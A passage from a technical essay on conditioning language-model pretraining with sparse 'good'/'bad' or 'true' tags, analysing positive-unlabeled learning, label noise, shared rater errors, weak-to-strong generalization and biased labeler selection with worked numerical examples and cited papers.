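One of their alternatives doesn't need the base rate. It measures how often a classifier ranks a tagged document above an untagged one. A classifier that does better on this test is also better at ranking reliable documents above unreliable ones. But in the example, even a perfect classifier would score only 0.80, because 39.8% of the untagged documents are as good as the tagged ones.

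### Writing under the tag needs no correction

Generation turns out to be easier than classification. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use an equivalent form of the random-draw assumption:

p(x | s=1) = p(x | y=1)

Tagged text has the same distribution as reliable text in general. An ideal model writing under the "good" tag reproduces this distribution, so its output has the same mix of subjects and styles as the reliable part of the corpus. Developers don't need to know c or the base rate to get this result.

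The random-draw assumption also makes carry-over mostly unnecessary. If labelers tag 1% of reliable documents at random, they tag about 1% in every subject, including medicine and tax law. Only small subjects have much chance of getting no tags. For a subject with 100 reliable documents, the chance is 37%.

Teisseyre and colleagues devised a test of whether positive examples were labeled at random. It trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples, treats the highest-scoring unlabeled ones as positives, and simulates random labeling many times. If the real labeled examples differ from the presumed positives more than the simulated ones do, labeling was probably not random. Passing the test doesn't prove that labeling was random, because the test needs a value for the base rate of positives and relies on the classifier to pick the right ones.

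If a network learns a rare tag only weakly, developers can strengthen the tag's effect with guidance. Under the random-draw assumption, this pushes in the right direction, because the tag multiplies a text's probability by p(y=1 | x) / π, which doesn't depend on the labelers' habits. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this factor can't exceed 1/π, which is 2.5 here. (Comparing with untagged text instead of all text raises the limit only to 2.52.) A text that is 90% likely to be reliable already becomes 2.25 times as probable under the tag, so guidance can steer a model away from obvious junk but does little to separate good text from excellent text.

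Developers can also use the limit to detect problems. If 40% of the corpus is reliable but the trained model makes many texts ten times as probable under the tag, then either the labelers did not choose texts at random or the model is wrong.

### Tagging good text, bad text or both

If most text already has a property, a tag for that property has little effect. For example, if 95% of a corpus is harmless, a "harmless" tag can make a text at most 1.05 times as probable, while a "harmful" tag can make it up to 20 times as probable. Tagging the rarer kind of text is therefore more informative, provided that the tagged examples are a random sample of their kind.

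"Good" tags and "bad" tags also help with different distinctions. For the 40% example, the table gives the factor by which each contrast favors the more reliable of two texts, before any exaggeration. It assumes random draws from both groups.

| Contrast | 99% against 90% likely to be reliable | 10% against 1% likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" tag against no tag | 1.1 | 10 |
| No tag against "bad" tag | 10 | 1.1 |
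| "Good" tag against "bad" tag | 11 | 11 |

A "bad" tag separates good text from excellent text. This is usually more useful than separating poor text from terrible text, as a "good" tag does, because developers want the best output. Contrasting the two tags helps with both distinctions. But any contrast with the "bad" tag depends on the model's estimates of very small probabilities, and guidance exaggerates any errors in those estimates too.

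Tagging only bad text has another drawback. The model has no "good" tag to write under, so developers have to work out the distribution of reliable text by subtraction:

p₊(x) = [p(x) − (1 − π) · p₋(x)] / π

This again requires knowing the base rate. Using guidance to push the model away from the "bad" tag removes that requirement, but doesn't generally produce the distribution of reliable text.

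For classifiers, Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, derived limits on the extra error that comes from having few examples. They assume random draws and a known base rate. If unlabeled data are unlimited, the limits are proportional to

- 2π/√n with n labeled positives
- 2(1 − π)/√n with n labeled negatives
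- 1/√n with n labeled examples of each kind and no unlabeled data.

At a base rate of 40%, the three numerators are 0.8, 1.2 and 1. A thousand good labels plus unlimited unlabeled text would therefore have a better guarantee than a thousand labels of each kind without unlabeled text. The comparison also favors labeling the rarer kind. These guarantees are upper limits on error, so the actual errors could rank differently, although Niu and colleagues' experiments on small datasets largely agreed with the limits.

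Rare examples take longer to find by checking documents at random. If 5% of documents are harmful, labelers have to check about 20,000 to find 1,000 harmful ones.

Whether labelers tag 1% of the reliable text, 1% of the unreliable text or both hardly affects the model's default behavior, because between 39.8% and 40.2% of the untagged text is reliable in each case.

### Checked and clean, or never checked

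Suppose labelers check a random 1% of the million documents and find 4,000 reliable and 6,000 unreliable. If they tag only the reliable ones, the 6,000 unreliable documents have no tag, just like the 990,000 that nobody checked, and more than half of the labelers' work is lost. Tagging only the unreliable ones would lose the other 4,000 verdicts in the same way.

Tagging both good and bad documents records every verdict, and the share of "good" among the tags gives the base rate directly. This is therefore the best choice if labelers can check a random sample of the corpus and reach a verdict on nearly all of it. If they often can't decide, the documents with verdicts are no longer a random sample. A third tag for "checked but undecided" would at least separate the undecided documents from those nobody has checked.

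Existing records often don't make these distinctions. Hammoudeh (2020) notes that patient records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but may leave out those they have ruled out. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) points out that a laboratory test may fail to show a molecule's activity for purely experimental reasons, so a test that detects no activity is weaker evidence than one that shows the molecule is inactive.

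The meaning of a missing tag also depends on how the tagging was done. In Maini and colleagues' densely tagged corpus, it meant that a classifier had rated the passage safe. Under sparse tagging, it usually means that the passage was never checked. If developers mix a fully checked collection with raw web text, a missing tag can mean either. Adding a "checked" tag to the clean passages would distinguish them from unchecked ones, and the tag would be as reliable as the check.

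Sometimes only one of two labels is practical to assign. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of fake online reviews. Several reviews of distant places posted from one internet address at the same time are good evidence of fraud. To certify a review as genuine, someone would have to trace the writer and confirm that they had visited the restaurant. Scientific papers are similar, since journals retract some bad ones but nobody certifies the rest as sound.

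For such material, developers can tag only bad text. The calculations above then apply only if the exposed fakes are typical of all fakes. Shajarisales and colleagues doubt that they are, because human judges are more likely to label cases they feel sure about.

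## How wrong can the labels be?

Labelers sometimes mark a bad text as good, although positive-unlabeled learning usually assumes that they never do. The effect depends on the kind of error and on how the labels are used. A classifier can learn the right rule from labels that are wrong 40% of the time, if the errors are random and there are enough labels. A language model writing under a tag reproduces the mix of text that carried the tag, including mislabeled text, so even random errors affect its output, however many labels there are. Errors that labelers share are a problem for both, and collecting more labels doesn't remove them.

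### Kinds of error

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the standard models of wrong labels. These models differ mainly in what the chance of an error depends on.

- Random noise: every label has the same chance η of being wrong, as when a labeler sometimes clicks the wrong button.
- Class-dependent noise: good texts get a "bad" label with probability ρ₊, and bad texts get a "good" label with probability ρ₋. A harm detector set to catch nearly everything has a low ρ₋ and a higher ρ₊.
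- Text-dependent noise: the chance of an error, η(x), varies with the text x. Raters who know the capital of France may still misjudge a claim about drug interactions.

Random labels carry no information when η is 50%, and class-dependent labels carry none when ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to 1.

### What random errors cost

Random errors don't change which rule fits the labels best, as Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Suppose that a rule for sorting texts is wrong about a fraction d of them. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong:

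disagreement = d · (1 − η) + (1 − d) · η = η + (1 − 2η) · d

As long as η is below 50%, the rule that makes the fewest real errors is also expected to disagree with the fewest labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of texts disagrees with 26%. If 45% are wrong, the figures are 45% and 46%, so it takes far more labels to tell the two rules apart.

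The resulting bound says that, with N candidate rules of which one is perfect, the best-fitting rule has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

2 · ln(2N/δ) / [ε² · (1 − 2η)²]

The table gives the cost of noise for a million rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure.

| Wrong labels | Cost factor, 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
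| 0% | 1 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 42,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 380,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 1.5 million |

The factor by which label errors multiply the number of labels needed is more useful than the absolute numbers, which are higher than necessary. The earlier bound for error-free labels was only 370 labels in the same case, and Laird later found a better bound for noisy labels.

By this measure, 2.8 labels from someone who is wrong a fifth of the time are as useful as one perfect label. If an expert's label costs fifty times as much, the less accurate labels are a better buy, but only if their errors are random.

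One can estimate the noise rate η without clean labels. A perfect rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels on average, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates η. Angluin and Laird use this to find an upper limit on η. They try 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, until some rule's disagreement rate falls clearly below the limit. If no candidate is perfect, the estimate mixes the labelers' errors with those of the best rule.

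Diochnos shows that, when one candidate rule is perfect, this approach also tolerates an adversary who chooses the labels of a random fraction of the examples, as long as that fraction is below 50%. If the adversary can replace the texts as well, a learner can guarantee an error rate below 5% only if the adversary controls less than 4.8% of the examples. Otherwise the adversary can pick a kind of text that makes up 5% of the data and add wrongly labeled copies until right and wrong labels for it are equally common. Anyone can publish web pages, so this matters for labels that come from the web.

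### Correcting the loss

A classifier can also allow for wrong labels during training. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived a correction for class-dependent noise. Write ℓ(good) for the loss on a text if the right answer is "good", and ℓ(bad) for the loss if it is "bad". When the label is "good", the corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ₋) · ℓ(good) − ρ₊ · ℓ(bad)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

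and the formula for a "bad" label swaps the two classes. Averaged over the labelers' errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that error-free labels would give.

For example, suppose 20% of the labels in each class are wrong and a classifier is fairly sure that a good text is good, so ℓ(good) is 0.1 and ℓ(bad) is 2. The corrected loss is −0.53 if the text is labeled "good" and 2.63 if it is labeled "bad". Since the text has an 80% chance of being labeled "good", the average corrected loss is 0.1, which equals the loss with the correct label.

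Dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ makes the corrected loss fluctuate more as the noise increases, so the classifier needs more data. The corrected loss can also be negative, as can the unbiased estimator for positive and unlabeled data. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the correction to more than two classes, where the loss can still be negative.

Natarajan and colleagues also show that a classifier can train on the noisy labels as they are and move its cutoff from 50% to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. Positive-unlabeled learning is a special case. If labelers tag 1% of reliable documents and everything untagged counts as bad, ρ₊ is 0.99 and ρ₋ is 0, so the formula gives 0.5%, the same cutoff as before. On an artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong.

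Both approaches need the noise rates, but developers can tune them on held-out data. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains that when the noise depends on the text, the same kind of correction needs each example's noise rates, which developers rarely have.

Another approach is to choose a loss that needs no noise rates. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels of a text add up to a constant C. With two labels and random noise,

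average noisy loss = η · C + (1 − 2η) · average clean loss

so the classifier that minimizes one also minimizes the other. Mean absolute error is symmetric. The logarithmic loss that language models use is not.

Wrong labels affect a model differently under absolute error and logarithmic loss. Suppose a model gives probability q to "true" for a group of true statements, 80% of which are labeled "true" and 20% "false". The average absolute error is 0.8 · (1 − q) + 0.2 · q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the model learns to ignore the wrong labels. The logarithmic loss is lowest at q = 0.8, so the model learns how often labelers say "true". *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows more generally that any strictly proper loss, a class that includes the logarithmic loss, leads a model to the noisy label distribution.

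Deep networks can memorize even random labels, and researchers are still developing symmetric losses to limit the harm from wrong ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making losses symmetric. Memorizing wrong labels is probably less of a danger in pretraining, because a model sees most documents only a few times.

A symmetric loss would not work for predicting text, though. Absolute error is lowest when all the probability goes to the most common next token, so after "My name is" the model would always give the same name. A language model needs a loss that teaches it the whole distribution, and if some tags are wrong, that distribution includes the errors.

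### Why the errors come back in the writing

A classifier only has to put each text in the right class. In the example above, q = 0.8 is as good as q = 1 for deciding that the statements are true. But a generator samples from the probabilities it has learned, so even a minority of wrong labels affects its output.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 claims in a corpus are false and that labelers get a random 20% of labels wrong.

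| | Tagged "true" | Tagged "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 560 | 140 |
| False claims | 60 | 240 |
| Share in the wrong group | 9.7% | 37% |

An ideal model writing under the "true" tag makes false claims 9.7% of the time. That is about a third of the original share, which is a useful reduction, but more labels won't lower it further. The rate of false claims would fall below 1% only if the labelers' error rate fell to about 2.3%.

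The "true" tag makes false claims less probable but not impossible, even if the model can tell exactly which claims are false. The tag raises or lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the claim's chance of being tagged "true". If 20% of the labels are wrong, that chance is 0.8 for a true claim and 0.2 for a false one.

Krestnikov's math experiments show how closely a real generator follows such a mixture. They used no tags, but the contradictory solutions in the training data serve the same role as right and wrong text behind one tag. With two random mistakes for every correct solution, copying the frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four mistakes for every correct solution, the shares were 20% and 36.1%. The model favored the truth somewhat more than the frequencies would predict, but still put most of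 the probability on mistakes. It favored mistakes much more strongly when they followed one consistent rule. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when such mistakes outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

Harm tags pose a different problem because harmful text is rare. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 texts are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless texts.

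| | Tagged "good" | Tagged "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 94,050 | 4,950 |
| Harmful texts | 100 | 900 |
| Share in the wrong group | 0.11% | 85% |

The "good" tag works well, since only 0.11% of the text with this tag is harmful, about a ninth of the share in the whole corpus. But 85% of the text tagged "bad" is harmless, so "bad" mostly means "the sort of text the detector flags". That might include medical advice, crime reporting and history. If developers use guidance to push a model away from the "bad" tag, they also push it away from these subjects.

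Perfect labels are most informative when they tag a rare property, but false alarms remove much of this advantage. A perfect "harmful" tag would make a harmful text 100 times as probable, whereas this detector's "bad" tag makes it only about 15 times as probable. For even half of the "bad" text to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

### Getting cleaner text from a noisy tag

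Developers can recover some of a classifier's robustness by changing how the model generates. The simplest method is to take the most probable answer instead of sampling. If 80% of the sentences labeled "true" about Australia's capital name Canberra and 20% name other cities, a model that samples will name the wrong city a fifth of the time, but always choosing the most probable city avoids those errors.

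Always choosing the most probable next token works best when the errors in the training data are scattered. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved problems by always choosing the most probable next character, the model trained on random mistakes was right 52.8% of the time, and the one trained on consistent mistakes was right 35.5% of the time. The method is less useful for long answers, because choosing the most probable token at each step may not lead to the most probable claim.

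Guidance can also help if both kinds of tag are available. With 20% random errors, a true claim is four times as likely to be tagged "true" as "false", and a false claim is a quarter as likely. Guidance multiplies each claim's probability under the "true" tag by the ratio of that probability to its probability under the "false" tag, which raises the odds of a true claim over a false one by a further factor of 16. In the example, the false share falls from 9.7% to about 0.7%. This assumes that the model has learned the exact probabilities and that guidance reweights whole claims. Applying guidance one token at a time only approximates this reweighting.

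Developers who use a tag at the end of the text to choose among drafts can also convert its probability into an estimate that a draft is true:

p(true | x) = [p("true" tag | x) − ρ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If the labels have 20% random errors, correcting for them changes a tag probability of 0.8 to 1 and a tag probability of 0.2 to 0. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives corrections of this kind, which leave training unchanged and adjust the probabilities afterward.

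All of these methods amplify whatever most labelers said about a given kind of text. If most labelers were wrong about it, the methods make the output worse.

### When the raters share a mistake

Labels that are right more than half the time on average can still fit a wrong rule better than the correct one. In an example from Angluin and Laird, every item belongs to the positive class. Labelers are wrong 60% of the time about one kind of item, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 48% of the time about the rest. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that wrongly excludes the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%.

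Errors much rarer than that can still teach the wrong rule. Suppose 90% of a set of true statements are familiar and 10% are surprising. If raters wrongly reject 2% of the familiar statements and 60% of the surprising ones, only 7.8% of all labels are wrong. The correct rule, which accepts every statement, disagrees with those 7.8%. A rule that accepts the familiar statements and rejects the surprising ones disagrees with only 5.8%, so it fits the labels better. More labels from the same raters would only make the learner more certain of the wrong rule.

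The correct rule still fits the labels best on average if every text has less than a 50% chance of being mislabeled, a condition called Massart noise. Labels for whether a text is true seem likely to violate this condition, because people often believe popular misconceptions and doubt surprising truths.

Write b(x) for the chance that a rater believes text x. Text tagged "true" then has the distribution

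p(x | "true" tag) = p(x) · b(x) / average of b

In this formula, truth affects the tag only by influencing what the rater believes. The tag therefore means "the rater believed it", and a model that learns it perfectly will write what raters believe.

Asking more raters reduces random errors but makes shared errors more consistent. If each rater has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a statement, the majority vote of 11 raters is wrong about 1% of the time. If 70% of raters believe a misconception, a majority of 11 endorses it 92% of the time.

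Harm labels have the same weakness. Toxicity classifiers tend to score text as more toxic if it mentions gay people or is written in African-American English. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that a widely used toxicity classifier had scored above various limits. The most strictly filtered model still produced some texts that the classifier scored above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". The study removed documents instead of tagging them, but errors in the scores would have affected tags too.

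The errors carried over into the models. Filtering made them worse at predicting every kind of text, especially text about marginalized groups and tweets in African-American English. The classifier also rated the filtered model's replies to those tweets as more toxic than its replies to other tweets, but human raters found no such difference.

Welbl and colleagues also found that after the strongest measures to reduce toxicity, most of the texts that the classifier rated as very likely toxic were false alarms according to human raters. One possible reason, as in the harm example above, is that when a model writes toxic text less often, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags, even if its error rates stay the same.

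The human raters didn't fully agree with each other either, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For toxicity, this disagreement isn't necessarily error, because the definition they used was language likely to make someone leave a discussion, and people differ in what would make them leave. A label that records raters' reactions is therefore close to the property developers want. This isn't so for labels of truth, because whether a drug interaction is dangerous doesn't depend on what raters believe.

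### Can a strong model correct its teacher?

A large language model has more knowledge than many of the people and small classifiers that label its training text, so it might be able to correct their errors. Research on this possibility is called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the best-known early result, in which a GPT-4-level model learned a task only from a GPT-2-level model's labels and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

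Recent theory explains this in terms of which of the teacher's errors the student can copy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students that learn a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a student inherits the errors its features can express and filters out the rest, so the teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good the student will be. In one example, the weak labels have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

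A student model can outperform its teacher only if their predictions differ. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gap in performance depends on the size of this difference. They find that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it comes close to the average of the teachers that different training data could have produced, and that a larger student can get closer to this average. Averaging removes errors specific to one teacher but keeps those that all the teachers share.

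The gains can be large in simple models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error divides the student's by four. The result depends on when the student's training stops, and under other conditions the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

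Stopping early also matters in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025). When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can then make it worse. Having few examples can have a similar effect to stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* points out that even a student with as much capacity as its teacher can't copy it exactly from a limited number of labeled examples.

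These results are mildly encouraging for sparse tags, because a model that sees few tagged documents, each only once or a few times, has little chance to memorize individual errors. But a large language model can represent almost any regular pattern, including the beliefs common to a certain kind of rater. So it will probably filter out labelers' occasional mistakes and copy the misconceptions they share, perhaps more faithfully than a smaller model would.

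A model that labels more text for its own training has the same problem. Diochnos notes that more than half of these labels may be wrong in some parts of the data. The majority label among neighboring examples can then override correct labels instead of wrong ones.

Unlabeled text also can't show which errors a student will inherit from its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabeled data and identical weak labels, but the student does better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. Choosing between teachers takes some clean labels, and the number depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation. If this holds beyond their simple learners, a small set of expert labels may be more useful for deciding which weak labels to trust than as tags in the training text.

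The students in this theory also differ from a language model writing under a tag, because they predict labels or values. They succeed when their predictions are closer to the truth than the teacher's. A language model could recognize true claims equally well and still write false ones 9.7% of the time when it samples under a tag with 20% random errors.

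## What if the labeled text is not a fair sample?

Even if every label is correct, a model can learn the wrong meaning for a tag, because labelers choose which text to check. They tend to check text that is easy to find, easy to verify or likely to interest someone. A model trained on their labels learns that the tag means "true and the kind of text people label".

Labeling some subjects more than others does little harm once a prompt has fixed the subject. But if labelers favor certain truths within a subject, their bias distorts what the model writes about it. If they tag nothing in a subject, the training data don't determine what the tag means there.

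### How the labelers' choices enter the tag

Suppose that labelers tag only true texts. With c for the share of true texts that they tag, the tagged texts have the distribution

p(x | s=1) = p(x | s=1, y=1) = Pr(s=1 | x, y=1) · p(x | y=1) / Pr(s=1 | y=1) = p(x | y=1) · e(x) / c

The first step holds because every tagged text is true, and the second is Bayes' rule. Bekker and Davis call the result a biased version of the positive distribution. Under the random-draw assumption, e(x) equals c everywhere and the bias disappears. Otherwise the model learns the product of truth and propensity, and more tags from the same labelers make its estimate of that product more accurate without removing the bias.

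Researchers use the confusing name "selected at random" for biased selection in which a text's chance of being labeled depends only on features the learner can see. This condition fails if labelers chose texts partly by the website they came from and the training data omit the web address.

### Measurements and politics

Suppose a corpus has a million texts, half about measurements and half about politics. Measurements are easier to get right and to check than political claims.

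| | Measurements | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| True texts | 450,000 (90%) | 250,000 (50%) |
| Share of true texts with a tag | 2% | 0.1% |
| Tagged texts | 9,000 | 250 |
| Chance that a text has a tag | 1.8% | 0.05% |

Every tag is correct, but 97% of them are on measurement texts. A model that uses only a text's subject will estimate that a measurement text is 36 times as likely to have a tag as a political one. Measurement texts are only 1.8 times as likely to be true, so the remaining factor of 20 comes from which texts the labelers chose to tag.

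The correction for random draws makes the estimates worse. Labelers tagged 9,250 of the 700,000 true texts, so c is 1.32%. Dividing the tag probabilities by c gives political texts a 3.8% chance of being true, although half of them are true. It gives measurement texts a 136% chance, which developers can recognize as an error because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Bias like this matters most when developers compare texts on different subjects. Suppose a model writes several drafts and the developers keep the one with the highest tag probability. A political draft that is certainly true has a tag probability of 0.1%. A measurement draft with a 10% chance of being true has a tag probability of 0.2%, so the developers keep the measurement draft.

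### When the prompt fixes the subject

If labelers tag true texts within a subject at random, the bias between subjects cancels as soon as the prompt names the subject. Write k for the subject and eₖ for its propensity:

p(x | s=1, k) = p(x | y=1, k) · eₖ / eₖ = p(x | y=1, k)

An ideal model asked about politics under the tag therefore writes only true political text, even though labelers tagged very little of it. With the tag but no prompt, it would write about politics once in 37 texts. Guidance exaggerates this imbalance too, reducing the share to about one text in 720 at a strength of γ = 2.

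A real network has to learn the tag's political meaning from 250 documents, and it may learn something simpler instead. Knowing that a text is tagged reduces the loss from predicting its subject by an average of 0.82 bits. Once the subject is known, knowing that tagged text is always true reduces the loss by only another 0.17 bits, mostly on measurements. Associating the tag with measurements therefore reduces the loss nearly five times as much as associating it with truth. If the network learns the first association as a tendency to use figures and units, it may fill its tagged political writing with statistics, whether or not they are true.

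Developers can reduce that reward by stating the subject at the start of each training document, before the value tag. The tag then adds no information about the subject, so it helps predict only whether the text is true. The same reasoning applies to a source or style that labelers favor. This method is untested with sparse truth tags, and Fan and colleagues' experiments with dense tags give some reason for doubt, since a web address and a quality score together did worse than either alone.

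### Obvious truths and formal prose

Within a subject, labelers may tag a true statement more readily if it is obvious or formally written. The prompt doesn't cancel this bias, because statements with and without these traits can answer the same question.

Suppose the political texts include 100,000 formal ones, of which 80% are true, and 400,000 informal ones, of which 42.5% are true. Formal texts then make up 32% of the true political texts. If labelers are ten times as likely to tag a true formal text as a true informal one, formal texts get 82% of the political tags. An ideal model's tagged writing is still entirely true, but most of it is formal.

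A weaker model might learn only the style. Its tagged political writing would then score 80% on an accuracy test, up from 50%, even though the model had learned nothing about which formal statements are true. Developers can detect this by checking whether the tag also improves accuracy among formal answers alone.

Obviousness is harder to separate from truth. Bekker and Davis describe the common assumption that positive examples are less likely to get a label if they resemble negative ones. A disease with few symptoms is harder to diagnose, for instance. If a true text's propensity is proportional to how likely such a text is to be true, the tagged distribution becomes

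p(x | s=1) ∝ p(x) · p(y=1 | x)²

Guidance with γ = 2 aims for this same distribution when the tag is fair, so the labelers' caution acts like guidance. Under a fair tag, a text with a 90% chance of being true gains three times as much probability as one with a 30% chance. Here it gains nine times as much. This helps keep junk out, but it also removes true statements that look doubtful. If a model steered this way were asked for a drug's side effects, it would tend to list the familiar ones and leave out the rare ones, though each sentence could still be correct.

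Biased selection also makes rare labeling errors matter more. Suppose a misconception and its correction are equally common in the corpus. Labelers tag 0.1% of the texts that state the correction and mistakenly tag 0.2% of those that state the misconception. Two-thirds of the tagged texts on that question would then state the misconception, despite the low error rate.

### What toxicity classifiers and quality filters leave out

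Welbl and colleagues trained language models on text filtered by a classifier. A harmless document is less likely to pass such a filter if it resembles text that the classifier rejects.

The three filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Welbl and colleagues found that with the strictest filter, their 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. The larger model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction loss rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most likely.

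Some of the resulting biases were new. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more on text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

Dialect was a different case because African-American English made up only 0.07% of the corpus's documents even before filtering. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in that dialect and 4.77 on tweets in what the study calls White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. When these tweets were used as prompts, the classifier found at least one toxic reply among 25 for 72% of the African-American English prompts and 59% of the others. With the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Both rates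 fell, but the ratio between them rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Human raters' average toxicity scores for the two groups were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

Average loss is a poor way to detect this kind of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on an n-token document by at most −ln(ε)/n. A filter that let through only one in a hundred texts about women could therefore add less than 0.005 to the loss per token on 1,000-token documents, while a typical loss per token is 2.4. A tag that is almost never applied to texts about a group of people could be just as hard to detect in the training statistics.

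Quality filters also favor some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a large school in a wealthier, better-educated or more urban area. Its ratings did not match the factual reliability of news sources. A model trained with "high quality" tags from such a filter would learn something about social class but little about accuracy.

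### Claims that fact-checkers choose

Professional fact-checkers look for claims that might be wrong. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, lists among its criteria whether a statement sounds misleading, whether it is significant and whether people are likely to repeat it. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rarely checked the same statement.

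The share of "false" verdicts is therefore a poor measure of how often people make false claims. If 10% of claims are false and checkers are 20 times as likely to examine a false claim as a true one, 69% of their verdicts will be "false".

This selection makes the "false" tag mean "false and prominent" and the "true" tag mean "true, though someone had reason to doubt it". The effect on the "true" tag is the opposite of the bias toward obvious truths. Fact-checks are therefore unusually useful for teaching a model to separate truth from plausibility, but much less useful for teaching it what ordinary accurate writing looks like, because fact-checkers rarely check routine information such as bus timetables.

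Partial checking can also mislead human readers about the claims that nobody checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people a mixture of true and false news headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated the unmarked false ones as slightly more accurate than participants who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, participants would have considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines when none had a warning. When some did, participants would have considered sharing 16% of the marked ones and 36% of the unmarked ones. Marking some true headlines as true removed the effect, presumably because participants could then tell that unmarked headlines had not been checked.

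This finding is about people. An ideal language model would not make the same mistake, because it would learn from the corpus how often untagged text is false.

### A subject with no labels

If labelers tag no political text, the tags are the same whether no political text is true or labelers never tag the political text that is true. "True" and "true and about measurements" also fit every tag equally well.

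The problem is less extreme but remains when labelers tag a little. As with the base rate, we can learn only a product from the tags, in this case a text's propensity times its chance of being true. A political text has a 0.05% chance of being tagged if half of such texts are true and labelers tag 0.1% of the true ones, but also if a twentieth are true and labelers tag 1% of those. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many such pairs fit the data perfectly. One of them has a propensity of 1 for every text, which would mean that every untagged text is false.

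*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) shows that the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/r, assuming that one of the candidate rules is perfect. Here r is a kind of text's share of the labeled examples divided by its share of all the positives, calculated for the most underrepresented kind. The paper also proves that no method can do much better. Political texts are 2.7% of the labeled examples and 36% of all the positives, so r is about 0.076 if each subject counts as a single kind. The same guarantee would then take about 13 times as many labels as with a fair sample. As r approaches zero, the number of labels needed grows without limit, however much unlabeled text there is.

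Their method also shows how a learner can learn the narrow meaning. Among the rules that accept every labeled example, it chooses the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled ones. With no political tags, "true and about measurements" accepts 450,000 texts and "true" accepts 700,000, so the method picks the narrower rule. A single correct political tag would rule out that rule.

A language model doesn't follow this procedure. It might still extend the tag to politics, but that would result from how the model itself generalizes. The same problem affects a set of certified facts, which is a heavily biased sample of what is true.

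### Weighting the labels

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, correct for biased selection by giving rarely labeled kinds of text more weight. A labeled text with propensity e stands for 1/e true texts, of which it is the only one with a label. The others are in the unlabeled pool, where the classifier counts them as false. With ℓ₊ for the loss if the right answer is "true" and ℓ₋ for the loss if it is "false", the corrected losses are

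- labeled text: (1/e) · ℓ₊ + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ₋
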